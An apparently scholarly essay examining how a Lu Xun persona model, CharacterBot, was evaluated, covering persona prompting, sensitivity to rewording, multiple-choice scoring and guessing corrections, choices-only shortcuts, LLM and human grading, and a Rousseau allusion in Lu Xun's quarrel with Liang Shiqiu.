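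Some evidence suggests that a label alone is a weak way to set a persona. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models the one-line system prompt "You are a philosopher." The prompt had no effect on an 18-item inventory of beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, but it changed some answers on a 42-question survey, notably towards the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual. If "You are Lu Xun" works in the same uneven way, it may change the answers about revolution but not those about translation, which a comparison of total scores could miss.

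Sample answers may steer a model better than naming a perspective. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that system prompts telling models to adopt a left-wing or right-wing perspective had little effect on most of them. Putting four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message had a larger effect, mainly on economic questions, and adding more examples strengthened it. A tester could likewise introduce Lu Xun with a few of his own answers. These would have to come from essays outside the test, and the tester would need to check that they do not give the model the position it will be asked for.

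Other parts of the prompt may matter as much as the persona. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) tried both second-person and third-person prompts. It also found that seemingly irrelevant changes, such as adding a Wikipedia paragraph or using a different text format, shifted most of the personality traits that models expressed.

### What political questionnaires show about rewording

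Nobody seems to have reworded the CharacterBot questions systematically, but researchers have done this for years with political questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old, but its design is still good. They found that ten of the twelve earlier papers using the Political Compass Test pushed models to choose an option. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements.

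They then took the two models that complied most readily, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and changed only the opening phrase, for instance from "your opinion" to "your view". Across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

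Changing the format had a similar effect. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. The multiple-choice format seems to have made these models more likely to agree, which is a reason to be wary of any test that uses only one format. GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice and open questions about Lu Xun separately, so the published scores do not show whether CharacterBot would take the same position in both.

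Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found comparable problems in tests of whether models share the values of particular cultures. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These trivial changes often moved the average answer by more than the typical variation between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the human answers of 15 countries).

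Khan and colleagues also examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives differently according to nationality. When the model had to favor one of two countries, its choices produced a ranking, but when the scale included "No preference", it chose that every time. The Lu Xun test has no "No preference" option, so a model with no view on an essay's subject has to produce one.

Bianchi and colleagues had ChatGPT expand an older survey to 200 yes/no questions about economic and personal freedom. They compared each model's answers after left-wing examples with its answers after right-wing ones, then rewrote the questions so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. A model that followed the content should have swapped its yeses and noes and kept the same political difference. In most models, the difference instead grew in the opposite direction. The researchers had randomly balanced "yes" and "no"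 in the examples, so the models were probably not just copying the more common answer. They suspect that the training data included similar questionnaires and that the models were responding to the type of question.

The exceptions were the small Gemma 2 model and two GPT-5 models, whose answers changed as expected. The GPT-5 models also did well in a final experiment that mixed original and reversed questions in six languages. Newer models may handle reversal better, but Gemma's result shows that size and newness don't fully explain the difference.

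### Steadier scores, and what they measure

Newer models also look steadier when researchers change the wording without changing the meaning. Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 items of their inventory and gave both versions to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99 and differed by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. When models answered the longer survey on two occasions, they chose different options 13 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

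Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with three political tests. They gave seven models ten different opening phrases taken from Röttger and colleagues' work, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the phrase:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

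Here $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their overall mean, and $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the part of that sum due to one factor, such as the phrase. On the economic scale of the 8Values test, the model accounted for 98.1 per cent of $SS_{\text{total}}$ and the phrase for 0.37 per cent. Even on the least steady of the five scales in the main results, the phrase accounted for only 1.69 per cent.

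This supports comparisons between models, but individual answers may still be unstable. Each score sums up dozens of answers, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. On the least steady scale, about 8 per cent of the variation came from neither the model alone nor the phrase alone. That remainder includes chance and the effects of any phrase that moved one model to the left and another to the right. Sakhawat and colleagues also left the test statements unchanged, because they thought rewording them could undermine the tests' validity. Their result is therefore little evidence about loaded or reversed questions.

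Their more troubling finding is that a scale can give steady scores without measuring what its name suggests. The Political Compass's economic scale had correlations above 0.9 with the economic scales of the other two tests. Its social scale supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, but across the models it had a correlation of only 0.027 with another test's measure of authority, compared with 0.719 with a measure of cultural progressivism.

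### What carries over to a single author

A score for agreement with Lu Xun could go wrong in the same way. Nearly all the models Sakhawat and colleagues tested fell in the libertarian-left part of the Political Compass. A modern assistant may agree with some of Lu Xun's complaints about authority and tradition without knowing that they are his. A test of such complaints would give consistent results but mostly measure the assistant's usual opinions, which is another reason to ask about his defence of literal translation.

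Unlike a political survey, a question about an essay has an answer key. If rewording changes the model's answer, at least one of its answers is wrong, provided that the meaning has stayed the same. Averages are also less helpful here, because each question concerns a different argument. It would be better to count a question as passed only when the model gets every paraphrase right. If CharacterBot had an 88 per cent chance on each of four paraphrases, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only

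$$0.88^4 \approx 0.60$$

of the time. If it always made the same mistakes whatever the wording, the figure would stay at 88 per cent. The true figure probably lies between the two, and its position would show how much CharacterBot depends on particular phrasings.

The steadiness of the newest models is only weak evidence that CharacterBot is steady, because CharacterBot started from a small model released in 2024. Its fine-tuning also used questions in one style from one question writer, which could make it steadier with familiar wording and less steady with other wording.

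Khan and colleagues' comparison with differences between countries can also be adapted to authors. A tester could give the same model the persona of Liang Shiqiu, the critic whom Lu Xun attacked, and put the same questions to both personas. If reordering the options changes the answers as much as switching personas does, the test cannot show much about either man. Liang and Lu Xun may have agreed on some questions, so a specialist would first have to choose those on which they differed.

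This needs little computing, since four wordings of 191 questions, each asked with and without the persona, come to 1,528 answers. Checking that every paraphrase keeps the point of the original takes the most time. In the question about classical texts, for example, changing "most effective critics" to "most likely critics" would alter the correct answer and make CharacterBot's reply almost entirely right instead of half right.

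## What a multiple-choice score measures

Wang and colleagues score the multiple-choice test, which has about 191 questions, by the share a model answers correctly. A model that picked letters at random would average 25 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval for 191 questions | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBot | 0.880 | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Tongyi Xingchen | 0.788 | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.72 |
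| Qwen2.5-7B, without the Lu Xun training | 0.787 | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.734 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.614 | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.49 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 0.073 | 0.04 to 0.11 | −0.24 |

The intervals show roughly how far a score might move if GPT-4o wrote another 191 questions of the same kind. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

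CharacterBot's lead over Qwen, the model it started from, is probably real, although their intervals overlap slightly. The lead is 9.3 percentage points, or about 18 questions, with an interval of about 2 to 17 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The order of the models in the middle is even less certain. Qwen is 5 points ahead of GPT-4o, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

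The scores for Tongyi Xingchen and Qwen differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but one question in 191 is worth about half a point. A single run over the same 191 questions can't produce both scores. Wang and colleagues may have averaged several runs, or the number of questions counted may differ between models.

The last column applies a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its score is then $p = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

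$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

On this assumption, knowledge accounts for 84 per cent of CharacterBot's answers and 72 per cent of Qwen's. But test-takers seldom guess blindly. If every question had two options that any sensible reader would rule out, a guess would succeed half the time, and the same calculation would give 76 per cent for CharacterBot and 57 per cent for Qwen. The correction also treats any reason for choosing the right option as knowledge, even one unrelated to Lu Xun.

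### A score far below chance

CharacterGLM, a role-play model with 6 billion parameters, got about 14 questions right. Random guessing would get about 48, give or take 6, so bad luck does not explain the result. It is also unlikely that CharacterGLM scored so low because it held the opposite views to Lu Xun. It would have to avoid the correct option more than nine times in ten, even on questions like the one about critics and creators, where one of the wrong options takes the same side as the answer key.

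More likely, CharacterGLM often failed to name an option. It was built for conversation, and a chatty reply without a letter would count as an error under Wang and colleagues' rule. If it guessed at random whenever it did name a letter, a score of 0.073 would mean that it named one in about 29 per cent of its replies. If the replies that named a letter were as accurate as Llama's, the share would be about 12 per cent.

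Failures of this kind are common in small models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave a range of models exam questions for Ukrainian judges and found no answer letter in 47.5 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to complete questions. He excluded those replies from the score. Counting them as wrong would have cut Llama's score by nearly half, so its 0.614 on the Lu Xun test may also partly reflect the format of its replies.

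A fixed preference for one letter could have the same effect. If CharacterGLM almost always answered D, and GPT-4o seldom put the correct answer at D, the score would be very low even if no replies were missing. Reading a few dozen of the raw replies would show which explanation is right. Until someone does, 0.073 is poor evidence of how well CharacterGLM understands Lu Xun, and it shouldn't serve as a baseline that makes the other models look good.

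### Why literature had not changed

A single point in these scores can depend on the reasoning in one passage, as the question about the state of Chinese literature shows. In the source essay, "An Overview of Contemporary New Literature", Lu Xun says that China has supposedly had its revolution, which may be true in politics, but that its literature has not changed. By his earlier reasoning, stagnant literature reflects the absence of revolution and progress, though revolutionaries may not like to hear it.

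GPT-4o's question asks why literature has not changed, and offers four answers:

- A: literary figures lack passion
- B: revolutionaries dislike literature
- C: there is no revolution and progress as a backdrop
- D: old-school figures have too much influence

The keyed answer, C, is fair but leaves out the point of the passage. Lu Xun was using the state of literature to cast doubt on the revolutionaries' claims about the state of the country. The question covers only the cause of the stagnation, so a model could choose C without detecting Lu Xun's mockery.

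Option B borrows wording from the passage but changes the meaning. Lu Xun said that revolutionaries might dislike his conclusion, while in option B they dislike literature. This would be a good wrong answer in a school exam, because a pupil who skimmed the passage would remember that revolutionaries disliked something. Most of the models tested did not have the passage, so they could not make this mistake, and without the passage option B is just an odd claim. Option A is a vague complaint about writers that could apply to any country.

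That leaves D as the serious alternative, and GPT-4o chose it. Wang and colleagues call this "distractor bias", meaning that the model relies on an option that sounds plausible but is irrelevant in context. The choice may have reflected GPT-4o's own opinion or Lu Xun's reputation as an enemy of tradition. Relying on his reputation would be a more interesting mistake, since it would show some knowledge of him but not of this argument. The choice of D is compatible with both explanations. It does suggest that the question was hard to answer from good sense alone, which makes it a better question than many.

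CharacterBot's correct answer is just as hard to interpret. It may have learned the argument from the essay, which was in its training data, or from elsewhere, perhaps from a speech on literature and revolution that Lu Xun gave at the Whampoa Military Academy in April 1927 (in English, *What is Revolutionary Literature?*). An answer that drew on the speech would arguably be better evidence of understanding than one remembered from the essay.

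CharacterBot may instead have picked C from the wording of the options. In the Chinese version, C is the longest, with 13 characters, while the others have 10 or 11. It is also the only option that repeats the question's word for "progress", and its phrase "revolution and progress" closely matches "change and progress" at the end of the question. An experienced test-taker who knew no Chinese history might well pick C. GPT-4o did not, so these cues don't always lead to C, but a model trained on GPT-4o's questions would have had more opportunity to learn them.

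### Reading tests without the reading

Qwen's 79 per cent may be the most important number in the results. The model reached it without any of Wang and colleagues' training, and CharacterBot answered only about 18 more questions correctly. Some of Qwen's success probably comes from the text it was originally trained on. Wang and colleagues say that language models typically train on books that may include Lu Xun's works, and they attribute Qwen and Tongyi Xingchen's lead over Llama to the amount of Chinese text in the two models' training. But more Chinese text could help a model by including more of Lu Xun's writing or simply by making the model better at understanding questions in Chinese.

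The plausibility of the answer choices probably accounts for some of the rest of the score. Educational researchers have studied this problem for decades, using students who took the reading section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, without the passages. A model that takes the Lu Xun test is in almost exactly the same position.

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) found that college undergraduates scored well above chance without the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better at this, and questions that were hard with a passage tended to be hard without it. They concluded that the task substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

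When the SAT was due for revision, its makers tested the new reading questions in the same way, as Powers and Wilson (1993) report in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. According to Education Week (1994), they gave the questions without passages to 350 high school juniors and compared the results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the complete test in a trial. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the students who had read the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. A later study of two forms of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, also found scores much better than chance, and it classed more than 60 per cent of the questions as flawed.

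Researchers long disputed what these results meant. In their reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the critics based their argument on the high correlation between students' scores with and without the passages. Freedle and Kostin disagreed that this made the test invalid. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), they reanalysed several of the studies critical of the test and looked at how the other questions in a set help a student who has to guess.

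The students' own accounts support the idea that they were doing more than guessing. In *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*, the strategies they mentioned most often were choosing answers that fitted the other questions and working out the missing passage's theme from the full set of questions. These strategies also tended to succeed.

Rewarding this skill might not matter much in a test of general verbal ability, which is roughly what the SAT is, because a student who reconstructs a passage about volcanoes has shown some of that ability. It matters more in a test about an author, because a model can work out what a sensible essayist would say about critics without drawing on Lu Xun's ideas in particular.

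The SAT studies also suggest an easy comparison. Researchers could put the 191 questions to educated Chinese readers who had not read the relevant essays. Nearly all of them would know something about Lu Xun from school, so it would be useful to hide from half of them whose opinions the questions concern. If the readers who were not told scored 70 per cent, most of Qwen's 79 per cent could be explained without Lu Xun's work. If they scored 40 per cent, Qwen would very probably be drawing on something it had read.

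### Options without the question

Language-model researchers have gone further than the SAT studies by removing the question too. In a choices-only test, the model sees only the four options and has to pick the correct one. Any score above chance must come from the options themselves or from memory of the test.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this, training it on one part of each test and measuring its accuracy on another. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, a widely used four-option test that draws on human exams, where chance is 25 per cent. It scored 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10 per cent. On a revised version of TruthfulQA, a two-option test about common misconceptions, it scored 83 per cent, where chance is 50 per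 cent.

Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro. The clearest case is YourBench, a system in which a language model reads a document and writes both the questions and all the options. The choices-only score was 61 per cent on a YourBench imitation of MMLU, compared with 39 per cent on MMLU itself. Of the tests they examined, the YourBench imitation is the closest match to the Lu Xun test, because GPT-4o wrote that test's questions and options from an essay in the same way.

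CharacterBot practised on roughly 1,600 multiple-choice questions, which gave it the same opportunity as Chandak's model to learn what correct answers look like. When Qwen3-4B saw only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, without the questions, it scored 23 per cent if it had not practised and 41 per cent if it had. That 18-point gain is twice CharacterBot's 9-point lead over Qwen.

CharacterBot's lead is small enough for such cues to be a serious explanation, but they may not be the cause. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can answer from the options alone does not necessarily do so when it also has the question. Qwen also probably already gets right many of the questions that cues would help with.

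Ovcharov's results are more reassuring about the untrained models. He tested whether filtering could remove questions that models can answer from the options alone, using 11,990 four-option questions from an official Ukrainian exam for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders, and removed any question that it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's choices-only score was 20.4 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected by chance. Most other models also scored close to chance. GPT-5.6, however, scored 51.5 per cent, so filtering with one model may not remove the questions that a better model can answer from the options alone.

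He also corrected for models' habits of choosing particular letters. If a model picks letter $j$ in a share $q_j$ of its answers, and the correct option is at that letter in a share $k_j$ of the questions, the habit alone should earn

$$\text{habit} = \sum_j q_j k_j$$

Llama 3.1 8B shows why this correction is necessary. It answered A 92 per cent of the time, and A was correct for 29 per cent of the questions, so its habit should have produced a score of 28.7 per cent. Its actual choices-only score was 29.2 per cent, which could be mistaken for a modest ability to recognise correct answers. After the correction, only half a point remained, compared with 26.5 points for GPT-5.6.

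GPT-4o had an excess of 1.2 points and Qwen3 32B had none. Since these older and smaller models gained so little from the options of a legal exam, Qwen2.5-7B probably did not reach 79 per cent on the Lu Xun test by reading the options alone. The comparison is imperfect, because a legal proposition is harder to judge on its own than a remark about literature, and people wrote the judges' exam. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new wrong options for 113 of the questions, its own choices-only score rose from 27 to 38 per cent. The sample is too small to establish an effect, but Ovcharov sensibly advises against using a model to write options for a test of its own family. GPT-4o both wrote options for the Lu Xun test and took it, but it seems to have gained little from this, since it finished behind Qwen.

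Applying the letter correction to the Lu Xun scores requires counting how often each letter is correct, which would take a few minutes with the dataset. The count would be particularly useful for CharacterBot, because if GPT-4o favours B, a model can learn this from practice questions and choose B whenever it is unsure.

### When success without the question is legitimate

A test can still be good even if models score highly on it when they see only the answer choices. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three science and general-knowledge tests, both with and without the question. With the choices alone, all the models beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on ARC, a test of school science.

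Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote before answering. Some relied on shallow cues. Given only the options of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the rest belonged in a kitchen. The hidden question was which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model answered incorrectly.

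More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options, or tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed at the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in meaning 83 per cent of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9 per cent of the time if it chose an incorrect one. Much like the SAT students, these models reconstructed the missing question and answered it. It is hard to call this cheating, since it requires some ingenuity and knowledge of the science being tested.

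The explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers, and Balepur and colleagues treat them as tentative evidence, though they passed several checks. Another model used the explanations to predict the chosen option more than 90 per cent of the time.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, built this defence into its method. It asked three strong models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It counted a question as having a shortcut only if the models answered correctly but guessed the question wrongly. On TruthfulQA, 83 per cent of the questions were answerable from the options, but only 6 per cent had a shortcut by this definition. Discarding every question that could be answered from the options would therefore remove many sound ones.

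The defence works for an author test only if the model also identifies the author, or if people who don't know the author would seldom give the correct answer. The options of the Lu Xun question about critics all discuss whether critics should also be creators, so nearly any model could guess the question. Guessing it is much less impressive than guessing a science question, because a model still needs to know the science to answer a science question. To answer the one about critics, it needs an opinion about critics, which it may have without having read Lu Xun.

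*BenchMarker* also found a flaw that makes models look worse than they are. A language model added wrong options to MMLU-Pro, which made the test harder, partly because some of the added options were actually right. The share of questions with a correct option marked as wrong rose from 10 to 22 per cent. For example, a question about how much an atomic number changes counts "zero" as correct and "does not change" as wrong.

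A wrong option is more likely to match a view the author expressed elsewhere when the author wrote 638 essays, as Lu Xun did. GPT-4o saw one essay at a time when it wrote the options, so it could not check the wrong ones against his other essays. He may well have complained in one of those about the influence of old-school figures on literature. In that case, GPT-4o would have lost a mark when it took the test for attributing to Lu Xun a view he held.

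### Controls for a test about an author

Three fairly easy controls would show how much of a score depends on the author. The first is the choices-only test, run on both CharacterBot and the original Qwen. The tester should put the correct option at each of the four letters in turn and average the results, so that a model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25 per cent. The tester can then ask each model to guess the question and whose opinion it concerns. If CharacterBot scores much higher than Qwen from the options alone but can't identify whose views they are, it has probably learned GPT-4o's habits.

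The no-persona control gives a model the complete question without telling it to answer as anyone. This control is more informative for Qwen and the other rival models than for CharacterBot, which was trained so heavily to answer as Lu Xun that it may do so even without the instruction.

The wrong-author control gives the model the persona of Liang Shiqiu instead, but still marks the answers by Lu Xun's key. If "Liang" scores 78 per cent and "Lu Xun" 79, the questions hardly distinguish the two personas, and neither score is much evidence about either man's ideas. Telling a model to be any Chinese writer of the 1930s may improve its answers by putting it in the right period, with its concerns about censorship and revolution. Detecting this effect requires a comparison with another writer of the period, because the no-persona control misses it.

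Only questions on which the two men differed are suitable. Literal translation is an obvious first topic, since Liang attacked Lu Xun's translations in print. Rewriting one of the wrong options to state Liang's actual position would improve the test further. A good simulation should then choose the keyed answer when simulating Lu Xun and the rewritten option when simulating Liang. If it chooses the keyed answer both times, the model may lack information about Liang, or it may favor the same answer under any name. Its answer without a persona would help distinguish these two explanations.

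There may be too few suitable questions. If only 40 of the 191 test questions concern a real disagreement, a score of 80 per cent on them would have a margin of about 12 points either way. But Qwen did not train on any of the questions, so it could be scored on all 1,914 instead of only the test set. That would shrink the margin around its 79 per cent from 6 points to less than 2.

CharacterBot needs a different version of this control, because a one-line prompt might not override a persona built through thousands of exercises. Researchers could train a second copy of Qwen in the same way on another essayist of the period, including practice questions written by GPT-4o, and then give it the Lu Xun test. Any improvement over the original Qwen would have to come from familiarity with the exam or the period. If the copy scored 85 per cent, for instance, only about 3 points of CharacterBot's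 9-point gain could be attributed to training on Lu Xun. Training the copy would cost about as much as training CharacterBot did, which is not very much for a model of this size.

Nobody seems to have published results from any of these controls for a test about a named author. Wang and colleagues report none, and the choices-only studies cover subjects such as science, law and common misconceptions, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who is supposed to be answering.

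### Removing the options

A test can also keep the answer key and drop the multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues recommend a format they call answer matching, in which the model sees only the question and answers in its own words. A second model then checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer, which is much easier than deciding what is true.

One study scored a model's answers to mathematics problems in several ways and compared each with a reliable automatic check. It measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model chose correct options for problems it could not solve unaided. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it had a reference answer to match. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 at matching. On a difficult science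 test, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when models had to produce answers instead of choosing them.

Without the answer options, a model would have to come up with the absence of revolution on its own for the question about Chinese literature, and option C's similar wording to the question would no longer help it. A tester could try this with the existing questions, using the text of each correct option as the reference answer.

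Many of the questions would need work before they could be used for answer matching, which requires each question to have one correct answer. When Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague without their options, they lost more than half. An essayist can give several reasons for the same opinion, sometimes in the same paragraph, and any of them could answer "Why do you think literature has not progressed?" A specialist could list the acceptable answers for each question or add enough context to leave only one. The matching instructions would also have to require the reason, since "no, they should not" is only half of Lu Xun's answer about critics and creators. A sensible answer that happens to coincide with Lu Xun's would still count as correct, so the tester would still need the no-persona and wrong-author controls.

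## Grading open answers for argument and for style

Open questions have no options that could give the answer away, but a grader has to decide whether each answer makes the author's argument. The grader must recognise the argument in new wording and must not give credit just because an answer sounds like the author. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the main grader, and it graded every answer for content and for style.

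### The marking instructions

To grade each answer, DeepSeek-V3 received Lu Xun's original text, the question and the model's reply. The instructions have no place for the reference answer GPT-4o wrote, so DeepSeek-V3 had to infer what a good answer would contain.

Wang and colleagues had the judge score each answer from 1 to 5 for content and for style, and told it to grade each without regard to the other. The content score covers whether the answer fits the facts of the text and the "ideas, emotions, or stances" in it. An answer loses content marks for being vague or off the subject. It loses style marks for modern vernacular Chinese, everyday words that don't suit the original, and a preachy tone.

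The instructions make it difficult to separate content from style. They count emotion as content, but readers detect emotion largely from wording, so an answer that leaves out Lu Xun's scorn could lose marks on both scores. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, also comments on and scores the style, then does the same for the content, all in one reply, so its verdict on style may influence the content score. Human markers show a similar halo effect when neat handwriting raises the mark for an essay, as it can. Grading content and style in separate requests would remove this particular risk.

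The rule against vernacular Chinese is also odd for Lu Xun, who defended writing in the vernacular. Wang and colleagues presumably meant to exclude today's Chinese, not that of the 1920s and 1930s. A judge that applied the rule literally would give higher scores to answers in more classical language than Lu Xun used.

### What the scores show

The table lists the judge's scores first, then the human graders' scores. Style matching is the share of passages from the rewriting exercises that the grader considered consistent with Lu Xun's original.

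| Model | Content, judge | Style, judge | Style matching, judge | Content, human | Style, human | Style matching, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBot | 3.214 | 2.885 | 0.937 | 3.758 | 3.550 | 0.917 |
| GPT-4o | 3.214 | 2.542 | 0.471 | 3.492 | 3.150 | 0.467 |
| Tongyi Xingchen | 3.172 | 2.823 | 0.534 | 3.008 | 2.667 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.828 | 2.818 | 0.456 | | | |
| Baichuan-NPC-Turbo | 2.620 | 2.052 | 0.518 | | | |
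| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.370 | 1.354 | 0.267 | | | |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 1.984 | 1.729 | 0.351 | | | |

To three decimal places, each average grade that DeepSeek-V3, the judge, gave for open answers equals a whole number divided by 192, so it probably gave one whole-number grade to each of 192 answers. If so, CharacterBot and GPT-4o tied on content with 617 points each. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 1 point, two models' averages need to differ by about 0.2 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. CharacterBot's lead over GPT-4o in style is well above 0.2.

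CharacterBot scored 0.386 higher than the original Qwen on content but only 0.067 higher on style. The style gain amounts to 13 points across all 192 answers, which could easily be chance. If CharacterBot had only learned to sound like Lu Xun, we would expect its style score to rise and its content score to stay the same. Style therefore cannot account for the improvement in content, unless some feature of Lu Xun's prose raised the judge's content scores without being captured by its style scores.

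CharacterBot's gain in style may have been small because training on reference answers that GPT-4o wrote in imitation of Lu Xun lowered its score, while training on third-person paraphrases raised it. GPT-4o's own answers scored lower for style than Qwen's, and so did CharacterBot's without the paraphrases.

For the rewriting exercises, the model practised on Lu Xun's own sentences, and its style-matching score more than doubled, from 0.456 to 0.937. Two measures that do not rely on a judge also rose. BLEU, which counts word sequences that a rewritten passage shares with the original, went from 0.115 to 0.293, and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, went from 0.233 to 0.410.

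Some of this may be memory, since CharacterBot was trained on all 638 essays, including the sentences it was asked to recreate. In one example from the dataset, the plain version describes readers who find some leisure "amidst their suffering", while Lu Xun's sentence has them find it "even amidst pools of blood". A model that imitates his style well might produce that phrase, but CharacterBot had seen the essay three times in training and could have recalled it. Sentences from essays outside the training text would make a better test.

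### Where the judge and the human graders disagree

The two human graders, one with a PhD and one studying for one, marked three of the systems. They put CharacterBot first for both content and style. Their Cohen's kappa of 0.72 is a single figure that does not separate content from style. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance would have produced 30 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.72 means that they gave the same grade about 80 per cent of the time.

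This figure compares the two human graders only with each other, not with the judge, DeepSeek-V3. On style, the judge scored Tongyi Xingchen above GPT-4o, by 2.823 to 2.542, whereas the human graders scored GPT-4o higher, by 3.150 to 2.667.

The human averages for open answers all fit whole numbers divided by 120, which suggests 60 answers per system with two grades each. With so few answers, and assuming the same spread of grades, a gap needs to be about 0.36 to stand out from chance. The human graders' gap between GPT-4o and Tongyi Xingchen is larger than that, and the judge's gap exceeds its own lower threshold, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. CharacterBot's lead over GPT-4o on content is only 0.27 among the human graders, so the two are still more or less tied there. If the graders marked answers to the same questions from each system, a question-by-question comparison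 might settle whether that lead is real.

The rewriting exercises may help explain the reversal. In those exercises, the human graders agreed with the judge that Tongyi Xingchen came closer to Lu Xun's style than GPT-4o did, and their scores were fairly similar to the judge's. The exercise supplies the content, so the graders had little to compare except style. In the open answers, the content varied, and the human graders ranked the three systems in the same order for style as for content. They may have given GPT-4o some credit for style because it had answered the questions better.

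That would be a halo effect in the human graders rather than in the judge. But the 60 answers may have been unusual, or Tongyi Xingchen may use old-fashioned phrases that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly and literary readers find fake. Wang and colleagues also do not say whether the graders knew which system wrote each answer. In any case, the human scores are not a reliable standard for correcting the judge's style scores.

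Across all seven systems, the judge's content and style scores have a correlation of about 0.85. This could be because style affected the content score or because better models were better at both, and it is hard to tell which from the published averages. The judge did not just give the same grade twice, since GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen on content but lower on style.

### Rousseau's head

Graders also have to decide how to treat knowledge from outside the passage. When Tongyi Xingchen was asked why Lu Sao's punishment was for a "crime of influence", its reply included a guess that Lu Sao was Rousseau, which Wang and colleagues counted as an error.

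*翻譯「可以省說許多話」* (Bai Liping, 2009) confirms that Tongyi Xingchen was right. The paper studies how Lu Xun and Liang Shiqiu used translations against each other. Bai notes that the writings in this quarrel spell Rousseau's name two ways in Chinese, 盧梭 and 盧騷 (Lu Sao). The quarrel began with Liang's article on Rousseau's views about educating women. Lu Xun replied with "Rousseau and Appetite", which has the first spelling in its title. The novelist Yu Dafu then wrote a life of Rousseau with the second spelling in its title. Liang answered that nobody could criticise romanticism without criticising Rousseau, its central figure.

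Bai also explains the title of Lu Xun's essay "Head". Lu Xun and Yu had both attacked Liang with quotations from the American novelist Upton Sinclair. Liang compared this tactic to killing with a borrowed knife, and remarked that Sinclair was an extreme socialist. Lu Xun wrote in "Head" that Liang was displaying a borrowed head, Rousseau's, rather than killing with a borrowed knife. The essay also mentioned a newspaper report about the killing of Guo Liang, a Communist from Hunan, and the public display of his severed head. Bai suspects that the joke carried a more serious accusation. In 1928, a year after many Communists had died, publicly hinting that an opponent had socialist sympathies could put that opponent's life in danger.

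A model that knew this background could explain the remark about punishment far better than CharacterBot did. But much of its explanation would come from outside the passage, and the judge has to grade "based solely on the provided original Lu Xun text". Under that rule, the model would get no credit for explaining that Lu Sao is Rousseau, and a strict grader could treat it as a departure from the text. The rule does have a purpose, because a grader who looks only at the passage cannot tell true background from confident invention, and inventions would do harm in a tool for pupils.

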